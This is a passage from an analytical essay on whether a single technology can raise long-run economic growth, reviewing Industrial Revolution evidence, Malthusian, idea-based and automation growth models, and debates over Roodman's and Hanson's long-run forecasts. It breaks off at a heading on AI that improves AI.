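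Both cases are weaker evidence than the cotton mills, because neither society had spinning machines or efficient steam engines during its best years. They show that leading the world in technology does not guarantee lasting growth, but they do not show that the machines of the Industrial Revolution would have failed there.

### Did technology create its own conditions?

People who think new technology caused the growth can also cite these comparisons. The Dutch had trusted public finances, colonies and a rich merchant class without an industrial revolution, and the French had outstanding scientists. If these conditions existed for generations and rapid growth came only with the new machines, the machines seem to be what had been missing.

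This argument works well against any theory that relies on a single condition, but less well against the view that Britain was first because it had several at once. That view is hard to test, however, because there was only one first industrial revolution and historians can always find another way in which Britain was unusual.

Older technologies also created some of these conditions. Printing made it much cheaper to share useful knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the opening of Atlantic trade to improvements in ships and navigation, mostly by the Portuguese. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that medieval watermills, and the skilled craftsmen who built and repaired them, influenced where English industry was located until the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Textile mills then made Manchester a world centre for machine tools in the 1820s, which increased the supply of skilled mechanics.

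Technology helped create the conditions for the Industrial Revolution as well as being its immediate cause. But Portugal's economy grew only modestly after the Portuguese developed new ships, while the same advances strengthened merchants in England. A technology's effect depended on who controlled its use, even when it eventually changed society. These changes also took centuries, which is too slow to count as a jump in growth caused by one invention.

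### Which sense of "alone" survives?

A new technology is not sufficient to raise growth in every society. The clearest evidence comes from cotton mills, where similar machines did much less for workers in some countries than in others. Growth accounting can attribute most of a rise in growth to a technology, as it did for American computers in the late 1990s, but it describes how the gain arose and is little evidence of whether the same technology would have produced it elsewhere.

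The claim that inventions triggered the Industrial Revolution is true in a limited form. Britain had the skills, markets and institutions to use new machines, but without a continuing supply of inventions its growth would probably have faded, as Dutch growth did. The trigger was a broad series of inventions rather than the steam engine, since growth was already rising before Watt and the early cotton machines did not need steam. Such inventions can raise growth soon after they appear only in countries that are ready to use them, and in 1800 Britain was too small a part of the world economy for its faster growth to make world growth jump.

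## What kind of technology can raise the growth rate for good?

Most inventions raise output once without changing its long-run growth rate, yet world growth rose after 1800 and has stayed higher. According to growth theory, an invention can raise the growth rate lastingly by freeing production from a fixed factor such as land, by supporting a larger population that then has more ideas, or by automating research that used to need people. In all of these cases, the effect depends heavily on how population responds.

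### Escaping from land

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until income per person is back at its old level. Suppose land's share of income is *a*, so that 1% more land would raise output by *a* percent. If the number of people and the amount of equipment both grow by 1% while land stays fixed, output per person falls by *a* percent. Income stays the same only if technical progress makes up the difference, so in the long run:

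growth of population and output = rate of technical progress ÷ land's share

If technology improves by 0.1% a year, growth is 0.3% a year when land's share is one third and 1% when it is one tenth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) considers one third a generous estimate for poor economies, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and some work needed little land. The adjustment can take generations. Bouscasse and colleagues find that wages in England could stay above or below their old level for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution.

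In this economy, a single invention that makes everyone 10% more productive eventually raises population and output by a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, if land's share is one third). Growth then returns to its old rate, so this is a large level effect. An invention that reduces land's share raises the growth rate itself: cutting the share from one third to one tenth more than triples growth, even if technology progresses no faster than before. But income per person doesn't rise as long as population absorbs all the growth.

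*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) models an economy that stops depending on land without any change in the pace of invention. People can make the same good on farms, which use land, labour and capital, or in factories, which use only labour and capital. Productivity grows at a constant rate in both, but factories start out so unproductive that nobody runs one. Population growth keeps wages constant in the farm economy, so the productivity a factory needs to break even stays constant too, and factory methods must eventually reach it. Labour and capital then leave the farms. In a simulation with 35-year periods, the move is more than 99% complete after three periods.

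Growth jumps in this model without any jump in technology, because better factory methods don't affect output until they are worth using. Growth can therefore rise suddenly without a recent important invention. The model also predicts that the value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

However, much of the faster growth comes from numbers that Hansen and Prescott chose in advance. They set farm productivity growth at 0.09% a year to match English population growth of 0.3% a year before 1800. They set factory productivity growth at 1.2% a year, about 13 times as fast, to match modern growth in income per person. Ending the economy's dependence on land lets people keep the gains from progress, but it doesn't make progress faster. If factory productivity had also grown by 0.09% a year, the economy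 would still have eventually stopped depending on land, but income per person would then have grown by only 0.15% a year (0.09 divided by labour's share of 0.6).

The model also takes population growth as given. Based on data since 1750, Hansen and Prescott assume that it rises to a peak of 2% a year when living standards have doubled, then falls to zero by the time people are 18 times richer than at the start. They don't explain why richer people have fewer children.

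### Could substitution away from land explain the takeoff?

The blog post *Explosive growth from substitution*, which relies on work by Bouscasse and colleagues, argues that the move away from land would have been enough to cause Britain's takeoff, even without any other productivity growth. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, but land rents hardly rose. If land had stayed as important as before, rents would have soared as it became much scarcer relative to everything else. The post credits steam power with the shift, and contrasts it with the invention of farming, which raised productivity just as much but left people dependent on land.

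The estimates discussed earlier allow a rough test. Bouscasse and colleagues find that land's importance roughly halved between 1760 and 1860. They estimate that this raised growth after 1800 by as much as an extra percentage point of productivity growth each year would have. That is a large part of the 1.6-point rise in British output growth.

That boost lasts only while land's share is falling, and the share can't fall below zero. The lasting effect is smaller. If productivity had kept growing at its pre-1800 rate of about 0.2% a year, the lower share would have raised the growth rate in the Malthusian formula from about 0.4% to 0.7%.

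Even this smaller gain requires population to grow. British population growth did speed up, which is a premise of the argument. With a constant population, needing less land would have mattered much less, because land per person would not have been shrinking. Substitution away from land plausibly explains much of Britain's acceleration, but without continued progress it can't explain two centuries of rising income per person.

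### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains where progress comes from. An idea differs from land or a machine because any number of people can use it at the same time. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. This gives:

growth of technology = constant × population

Combining this with the Malthusian formula gives:

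growth of population = constant × population ÷ land's share

The growth rate now rises in proportion to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This faster-than-exponential growth needs no special invention to start it. World population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. In Kremer's estimates, each additional billion people goes with about half a percentage point more growth. Those estimates would imply growth of 0.85% a year for the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900, and the actual rate was 0.83%. Roodman (2020) fits a related curve to world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

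In Kremer's simplest model, a single invention raises the growth rate for good. An invention that makes everyone 10% more productive supports a third more people, who have a third more ideas every year, so growth is a third faster. Doubling the growth rate would take an invention that made the whole economy 26% more productive. Farming could easily have raised productivity that much. Steam engines fell far short, having barely raised Britain's output by 1800.

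The end of the last ice age provides a test of the model. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most people and should have advanced fastest. The table compares each region's population density around 1500 with the model's prediction. Kremer chose the model's constant to fit the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa).

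| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer judges that the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, and had forgotten how to make bone tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If progress had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would have had a one-in-24 chance of ranking in this order.

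One in 24 is suggestive, but four regions are a very small sample, and the Old World also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also gets the size of the differences wrong. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and it fits the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's estimates for the whole world. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality explain part of this.

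The test works only for regions without contact. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere, not because it has invented a lot itself. The theory therefore doesn't imply that countries with more people should grow faster today.

### Why a better research tool may not be enough

Kremer's simplest equation fails for the modern economy. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, but income per person in the United States went on growing by about 2% a year. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains this with a theory known as semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find as people accumulate more of them. In simplified form:

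growth of ideas = constant × number of researchers ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

Here, the stock of ideas means productivity, so 1% more ideas raises output per worker by 1%. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the equation is the same as Kremer's, with researchers in place of population. If β is 3, each time productivity rises by 1%, it takes 3% more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

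For growth to stay constant, the number of researchers has to grow exactly β times as fast as the stock of ideas. Researchers can grow faster than population for a while, but not forever, because they can't become more than the whole population. Therefore:

long-run growth of income per person = population growth ÷ β

Jones also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. This changes the constant but leaves long-run growth proportional to population growth. Using the research data discussed earlier, he estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, 0.2 for computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. With β at 3, population growth of 1% a year supports long-run growth in income per person of 0.33% a year.

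Suppose a new instrument makes every researcher twice as productive, which has the same effect as doubling their number. With β at 3 and population growing by 1% a year, growth in income per person jumps from 0.33% to 0.67% a year. But because ideas accumulate faster, they get harder to find faster. Half of the extra growth is gone after about 40 years, and growth eventually returns to 0.33%, with income 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. The instrument therefore has a level effect, though people measuring growth during the first few decades could easily mistake it for a permanent change in the growth rate.

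Better training for researchers also has a level effect. If each year of education makes researchers 5% more productive, lengthening their training raises growth only while the training keeps getting longer. But if research tools kept improving, making researchers 5% more productive every year, effective research would grow by 6% a year instead of 1%, and long-run growth would be 2%.

But research tools have been improving for a long time. American researchers got computers and much better instruments during the decades that the estimate of β covers, and it still took more and more researchers to keep productivity growing. To raise growth permanently, a new tool would probably have to keep improving faster than earlier tools did, or replace researchers altogether. If machines could do the research, the amount of research could grow as fast as people could build machines, and long-run growth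 would no longer depend on population.

The link between population and growth is hard to see in American history. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person was remarkably steady. Jones can reply that Americans use ideas from the whole world and that the United States has not yet reached its long-run growth rate. He estimates that population growth explains only about 20% of American growth since 1950, and that the rest came from the temporary gains in schooling and research described earlier and from the lowering of barriers that had kept people out of the jobs they were best at. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any growth record is consistent with an economy that has not yet reached its long-run rate.

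### Why did growth speed up if ideas get harder to find?

Before 1800, new ideas such as improvements in farming supported a larger population, and some of the additional people had further ideas. In the equations above, this feedback makes growth accelerate only if land's share multiplied by β is less than one. If land's share is one third and β is 3, the product is one and the growth rate stays constant. If land's share falls to one tenth with β still at 3, growth accelerates.

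Nobody knows what β was among farmers and craftsmen, and it may have been much lower than in modern laboratories. But the calculation suggests another reason why needing less land for production could have mattered so much. Each improvement then supports a larger increase in population, which strengthens the feedback from people to ideas.

The feedback explains growth in population better than growth in income. Kremer's fuller model adds a limit on how fast population can grow. If the limit is 2% a year and land's share is one third, technological progress faster than 0.67% a year raises income per person however many children people have. Kremer then assumes, as the modern evidence suggests, that people with high enough incomes have fewer children.

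In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) try to explain the fall in births. Parents in their model divide their time between working and raising children, and choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. When technology hardly changes, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so school has little value. When it changes quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and school becomes more valuable because it teaches children to judge new methods. Educating a child takes time, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more.

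Faster technological progress has opposing effects on births. It makes parents richer, so they can afford more children, but it also gives them a reason to have fewer and educate each one more. In Galor and Weil's model, the first effect is stronger at the beginning, so population and income rise together. Later the second effect becomes stronger and population growth falls. By then a larger and better-educated population is speeding up progress, which makes education even more valuable.

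European history broadly follows this pattern. Output in western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, and population growth absorbed about two thirds of the increase in both periods. That share fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870 and to 20% between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in 1901–10.

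The details of the timing fit the theory less well. Birth rates peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, although Britain had industrialized much earlier. If the speed of technical change in each country had been the main cause, the British birth rate should have started falling well before the German one. Other causes that Galor and Weil mention, such as higher wages for women, may have contributed.

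If the theory is right, a technology that speeds up progress can raise gross world product long before it makes people much richer, because at first much of the gain goes into population growth. When families later become smaller, more of the gain goes into income per person. Slower population growth can also weaken the feedback from people to ideas, because the number of researchers eventually grows more slowly too.

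### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) simulates the world economy from 25,000 BC, combining ideas, land and family size. Even when inventors receive a constant 0.5% of output, the simulation produces thousands of years of almost constant income followed by a sharp rise at roughly the right time. The rise comes from population and ideas building on each other until progress outpaces population growth, without any particular invention setting it off.

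This depends on a condition much like the one above. Ideas have to raise productivity faster than population growth lowers it by making land scarcer. Otherwise, technology and population keep growing but income never takes off. Jones assumes that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly, with a β of 0.5. At the later estimate of about 3 for the modern United States, the two forces would roughly cancel, and the model would produce no industrial revolution unless land's share fell. An industrial revolution was therefore inevitable only under assumptions that are hard to check.

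To match the population record exactly, Jones lets the share of output that goes to inventors change over time. He interprets this share as a measure of property rights, broadly defined to include patents, prizes and other institutions that let inventors profit from their work. In the simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as they did between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and a larger stock of existing ideas, which makes new ones easier to find, accounts for a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from inventors' larger share of output.

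That share rises from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth. When Jones keeps it at 0.4%, an industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. By this calculation, the institutions that rewarded invention strongly affected when modern growth arrived, but not whether it did.

Jones has no data on property rights before the modern era, which weakens the result. He sets the twentieth-century share at 5%, partly by comparison with research spending in rich countries, and for earlier periods chooses whatever share makes the simulated population match the real one. Some of the resulting figures are implausible as a measure of property rights. The share is about as high in the fifth millennium BC as in the nineteenth century, and more than twice as high in the eighteenth century as in the nineteenth, when patents were becoming more important. Anything else that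 led more people to invent, such as better schools or the scientific methods that Mokyr emphasizes, would appear in the simulation as better property rights. The 300-year delay is therefore good evidence that population growth alone can't explain the speed of modern growth in this model, but weak evidence that better property rights were the other cause.

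## Does the very long record show sudden jumps or steady acceleration?

In Jones's simulation, ideas and population reinforce each other for thousands of years until growth takes off. If history worked like that, the Industrial Revolution was one stage of a long acceleration, and other inventions would probably have served almost as well as steam engines and spinning machines. If growth stayed roughly constant for long periods and jumped a few times, something specific must have changed at each jump, and a new technology is an obvious candidate.

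Researchers have fitted both sudden jumps and steady acceleration to estimates of gross world product that go back thousands or even millions of years. Growth certainly rose over that time, but the early figures are too poor to show which pattern is right. The main model of each kind also implies faster growth in recent years than actually occurred.

### Three phases of growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) presents the best-known model with jumps. It divides world output since two million BC into three phases, each with its own constant growth rate. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version.

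| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy | Speed compared with the phase before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times as fast |

In this model a new phase begins as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Suppose one thousandth of an economy doubles every 9 years while the rest doubles every 900. The small part overtakes the rest after about 90 years, and from then on it largely sets the growth rate of the whole. Hanson combines the old and new parts with this formula:

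total output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the two parts add up. A higher value makes the change from one phase to the next more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so farming arrived abruptly and industry slowly. He suggests this is because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and workers, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

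On this view, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history affected the long-run growth rate. To explain the industrial phase, Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the new pace before the whole economy did. He found that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. He takes this as weak evidence that the new element was a network of specialists who shared knowledge in writing, and he doesn't credit the industrial phase to steam or any other machine. So even the leading model with jumps gives little support to the idea that a single invention caused the last jump.

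Hanson then estimated that if a fourth phase were faster than industry by the same factor as in one of the earlier changes, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a phase could well begin within a century. He issued a substantially newer version in October 2000, and Roodman, who cites a version from that year, describes the projected doubling time as a matter of days.

These forecasts depend on only two earlier changes. Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the phase before hunting. He also fitted a model that adds four growth phases together. It matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its forecasts for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

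Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data that ended in 1900. The four-phase model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-phase model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth.

Growth since 2000 has been slower than the preferred version predicts. When the old and new parts are equal, around 2020, the formula makes total growth the average of their growth rates, which are about 0.08% and 11% a year. The world economy should then have been growing by about 5.5% a year, but it grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The data Hanson used include an allowance for better and more varied goods, but that would add only about 0.7 points to the actual rate.

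### A curve that reaches infinity

The case for steady acceleration goes back to a 1960 forecast described in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues plotted world population since the birth of Christ, found that it had grown faster as it got larger, and extended the curve, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, but growth that accelerates in this way does reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

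Population growth departed from the curve, peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968 and falling by half by 2020. Slate Star Codex's *1960* shows a similar pattern in world output. Its doubling time shrank along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but the trend broke around 1960.

Roodman's model is a more careful version of the same idea, applied to output instead of population:

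growth rate = constant × (gross world product)^B

If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's simplest model of population and ideas. Any value above zero gives faster-than-exponential growth. Roodman adds a small constant loss and random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can affect all later growth. He then estimates the model's four parameters from data that start in 10,000 BC.

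Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the pattern held from there, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and output would be infinite by about 2060. Roodman's model gives an earlier median date, 2047, because it implies that growth should already have been faster than it was. The 95% range is 16 years either way.

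The shocks make the timing of takeoff very uncertain. When Roodman ran the model forward repeatedly from 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC in one of twenty simulated histories and still hadn't done so by AD 5000 in others. A single invention, such as an early wheel, could therefore bring takeoff forward by centuries in the model as its benefits accumulated, though takeoff would almost certainly have come eventually without it.

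### What does a forecast of infinity mean?

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He thinks a good model of the past can fail when output goes far beyond the range it was fitted to, because something that was safe to ignore becomes important. For example, real inventions take time to spread, but in his equation every gain raises growth everywhere at once. Allowing for delays would rule out infinite output but not enormous growth. People might also change how much they invest as growth speeds up, which the equation doesn't account for.

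Natural resources are another omission. Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up resources that otherwise renew slowly. The economy took off as before, but then resources ran out and output collapsed. He concludes that the long record suggests the economy is unstable and could boom or crash, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another boom.

Even this weaker conclusion calls for caution, because Roodman's model has matched recent data poorly. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows by 6.5% a year in 2019 and by almost 9% in 2026, while actual growth is about 3%. The forecast date has also moved later as data were added. Roodman's method gives a median date of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019.

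Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, and that the present one may be a pause of about a century. This is possible, but the feedback from people to ideas has weakened as families in rich countries have become smaller. Growth would return to the old trend only if something replaced population growth in that feedback.

### Did the Industrial Revolution break the trend?

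AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, which corresponds to a B of one. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots doubling times against output, and the Industrial Revolution appears almost exactly on trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and takes no position on whether the Industrial Revolution was a drastic departure. The graph's doubling times run from thousands of years to a couple of decades, so growth twice as fast as the trend predicts would look like a small deviation.

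Roodman's test is better because it allows for randomness in history. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 possible futures and checked where the actual figure fell among them. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the earlier data by then included some of the faster growth. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row among the 14 dates he tested would be about 1%. The four figures since 1990 were all unexpectedly low.

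Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Steady acceleration describes the broad pattern, but it doesn't account for how quickly growth rose after 1700 or how stable it has been recently.

The equation works much less well for world income per person. In Roodman's fit, the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC. He suspects this is because incomes rose so abruptly in the last few centuries. Most of the long acceleration in output came from population growth, so the case for a sudden change is stronger for living standards than for gross world product.

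### How good are the early figures?

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the income Angus Maddison considered enough for bare survival. For dates before 1500 that lack an income estimate, Roodman assumes that income rose along with population. He admits this can go wrong. His series shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

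The population figures are little more reliable. Researchers have copied and adjusted one another's estimates, so the estimates could be inaccurate even though they rarely differ by more than 30%. A widely used database gives uncertainty ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900.

Older population figures can contain mistakes. Hanson relied on a 1984 estimate that about half a million people were alive between one million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman multiplied that study's land area by its population density and got 9.65 million. Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people in two million BC is also doubtful, because it comes from genetic evidence about how many people alive then have living descendants, and the total population could have been much larger. With 100,000 people at the start, population would have doubled about every 370,000 years in the hunting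 phase instead of every 224,000.

Roodman checked whether such errors matter by lowering all his figures in line with their uncertainty, and then by raising them. Lowering them gave a B of 0.49 and a median date of 2050, while raising them gave 0.62 and 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all go in the same direction, but less so about an error at a single date, such as AD 1, which would make growth look too slow before that date and too fast after it, or the reverse.

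We can be sure of the modern acceleration without any of these figures. World income per person was about $1,100 a year in 1820. If it had grown by 1% a year over the previous 500 years, it would have started below $8, and nobody could have lived on that. We remain uncertain whether growth was already speeding up in the thousands of years before the modern acceleration.

### The dispute over growth before 1700

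*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that there is almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily over the very long run. Garfinkel examined the standard population figures and several newer archaeological datasets, and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The results also depend on the method. Garfinkel fitted population data ending in 1700 to an equation in which the growth rate varies with a power of population size, and the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero means constant growth, so he could not rule that out.

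Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely as steady acceleration that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, a fairly brief change from a slow-growing kind of economy to a fast-growing one. Farming economies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, few people could read, and organized research hardly existed. Much of that changed within a few centuries. He also points out that growth took off first in Britain, although China had roughly 30 times as many people, which would be surprising if a larger population were the main cause of faster progress.

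The point about Britain is a good objection to using population to explain where growth began, but a weaker one to Roodman's equation, which describes only the world total. British inventors could use ideas from all over Europe and Asia, so many more people contributed to British technology than lived in Britain.

Roodman replies in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel mostly tested the wrong claim. Kremer's simplest model requires B to be one, but growth accelerates without limit as long as B is above zero. Evidence against a B of one therefore doesn't refute Roodman's estimate of 0.55. This is correct, and most of Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 is above zero. But the range also includes zero, so data from before 1700 aren't enough to show that growth accelerated at all. Roodman's more precise estimate depends heavily on the last few centuries,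 when both sides agree that growth rose.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling-time test described earlier, defends steady acceleration in the same discussion by looking at growth within the farming era. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The standard population figures imply only about 40-fold growth over that period, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano concedes that an error in the figure for AD 1 could invalidate the argument. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is not far from 40-fold given how uncertain the early figures are.

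Christiano also objects that Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters to Roodman's four, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Growth also clearly rose gradually after 1500, which is hard to reconcile with three constant rates. Garfinkel answers that a phase transition could take several centuries and need not look like a neat switch between two rates. Population growth after 1500 also had an unusual cause, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The figures are unreliable even for recent periods, since estimates of China's population made as late as the 1970s differed by up to 15%.

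This dispute may matter less for forecasts than it seems to. Roodman is open to the idea that growth rises in episodes, and points out that if a series of ever-faster phases like Hanson's continued, it would also lead to a forecast of infinite growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. If growth has jumped twice before, it could jump again, but two jumps in 10,000 years, with uncertain causes, are very weak evidence of when the next would come or whether a particular technology would trigger it.

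### How large would an equal jump be today?

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, considers the Industrial Revolution a misleading precedent for AI, though people who expect AI to raise growth tenfold often cite it. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02% between 1850 and 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. But individual years with growth of at least 0.7%, ten times the average, were already fairly common before the Industrial Revolution, whereas years with ten times the average growth are much rarer in the modern world.

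Clancy therefore measures the jump against the normal year-to-year variation in growth. Suppose, for illustration, that growth used to vary by about 5 percentage points between years. The rise from 0.07% to 1.02% would then be about a fifth of the normal variation. If growth now varies by 3 points, a jump of the same relative size would add about 0.6 points. Using the actual data, Clancy finds that such a jump would take growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

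He is right to distrust the ratio, because it depends on dividing by a number close to zero. If growth before the change was 0.03% a year, as Crafts and Mills estimate, the growth rate rose more than 30-fold. For Britain's total output, which includes population growth, the growth rate rose only about fourfold between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Estimates that range from fourfold to more than 30-fold are a poor basis for predicting a tenfold rise.

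Variation between years is also a questionable standard. In a farming economy, much of it came from harvests, wars and disease, and some reflects errors in the data. This variation affects how hard it was to notice a change in the trend, but it has little to do with what caused the change or how much it mattered. Growth of 0.7% in a single year was ordinary in medieval England, but growth of 1% a year sustained for generations, with a rising population, was new.

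Still, a different method gives a figure close to Clancy's 2.8%. Adding the British increase of 0.95 percentage points to the 2% a year typical of the United States gives almost 3%. The effects on living standards would also be similar. After a century, people are 2.6 times as rich with annual growth of 1.02% as with 0.07%, and 2.2 times as rich with 2.8% as with 2%. So 2.8% is a reasonable modern equivalent if the question is how much better off the Industrial Revolution made people within a few generations.

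Growth in world output has risen tenfold once, from about 0.3% a year before 1820 to around 3% in recent decades. But that rise took more than a century and included much catch-up growth, so it doesn't show that growth could rise tenfold within a decade or two of a new technology.

The size of an earlier jump does not limit what a different technology could do, so neither 2.8% nor a tenfold rise is a forecast. *Explosive growth from substitution* suggests that the precedent is more useful for identifying the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration and asking how far it operates today. A shortage of land limited growth then, and the number of researchers may limit it now, so much depends on whether machines can do research.

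## Could automating labour and research raise the growth rate?

A modern economy can build more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. If capital receives a third of income, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only about 26%. Labour therefore limits growth today much as land did in farming economies. Steam engines did not remove this limit, because people still had to tend the looms, dig the coal and design the next engine. AI might remove it if it could do both production work and the research that leads to better techniques.

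### When machines do every task

If machines could do every job, including building more machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Each year the capital stock grows by what people invest, minus what wears out, so:

growth of output = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If people invest 20% of output, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years' output, and 5% of it wears out each year, then capital grows by 3% a year (0.2 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05). Under full automation by machines no more productive than today's capital, output would grow at the same rate as capital. The world economy already grows by about 3% a year, so this kind of automation would not speed up growth.

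Automation would let higher investment raise the growth rate permanently. If people began to invest 30% of output, growth would rise to 7% a year and stay there. In today's economy, the same change would raise growth to about 4.3% at first, but growth would then fall back to 3%, because higher investment raises the level of output and not its long-run growth rate.

Growth of 20% a year would require either output per unit of capital to rise from 0.4 to 1.25 or investment to rise to 62.5% of output. At 1.25, a machine produces goods worth its own cost in under ten months. A machine worker that cost $50,000 and did work worth $62,500 a year would qualify, which doesn't seem far-fetched for work done on a computer. But computers go out of date faster than buildings. If a fifth of the capital stock wore out each year, machines would have to earn back their cost in six months for the same growth.

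Steady technical progress, which gives steady growth in an ordinary economy, makes growth accelerate in a fully automated one. If the output from a given value of machines rises by 2% a year, growth starts at 5%, with three percentage points from more machines and two from better ones. Better machines also produce new machines faster, so growth keeps rising and reaches 20% after about 53 years. If machines improve by 10% a year, growth starts at 13% and passes 20% within seven years.

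The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of many such models that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research. This follows only if machines are cheap compared with what they produce, or keep improving. Natural resources could also replace labour as the limit on growth. The formula for a Malthusian economy would then apply again, with machines multiplying instead of people. If land and other resources received 5% of income and technology improved by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 20% a year (1% ÷ 0.05), but with 20% of output invested, it would take more than a century to come close.

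Automating only some tasks has much smaller effects. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. They begin with a model by Joseph Zeira in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest:

long-run growth of income per person = rate of technical progress ÷ (1 − automated share of tasks)

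Under one simple formula, if technology improves by 1% a year, income grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths. But automation continued throughout the twentieth century, and neither growth nor capital's share of income rose as the formula predicts. Aghion and colleagues think the reason may be that tasks which are hard to improve limit the gains from automating the others. In that case, growth could stay steady even with nearly everything automated.

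### AI that improves AI

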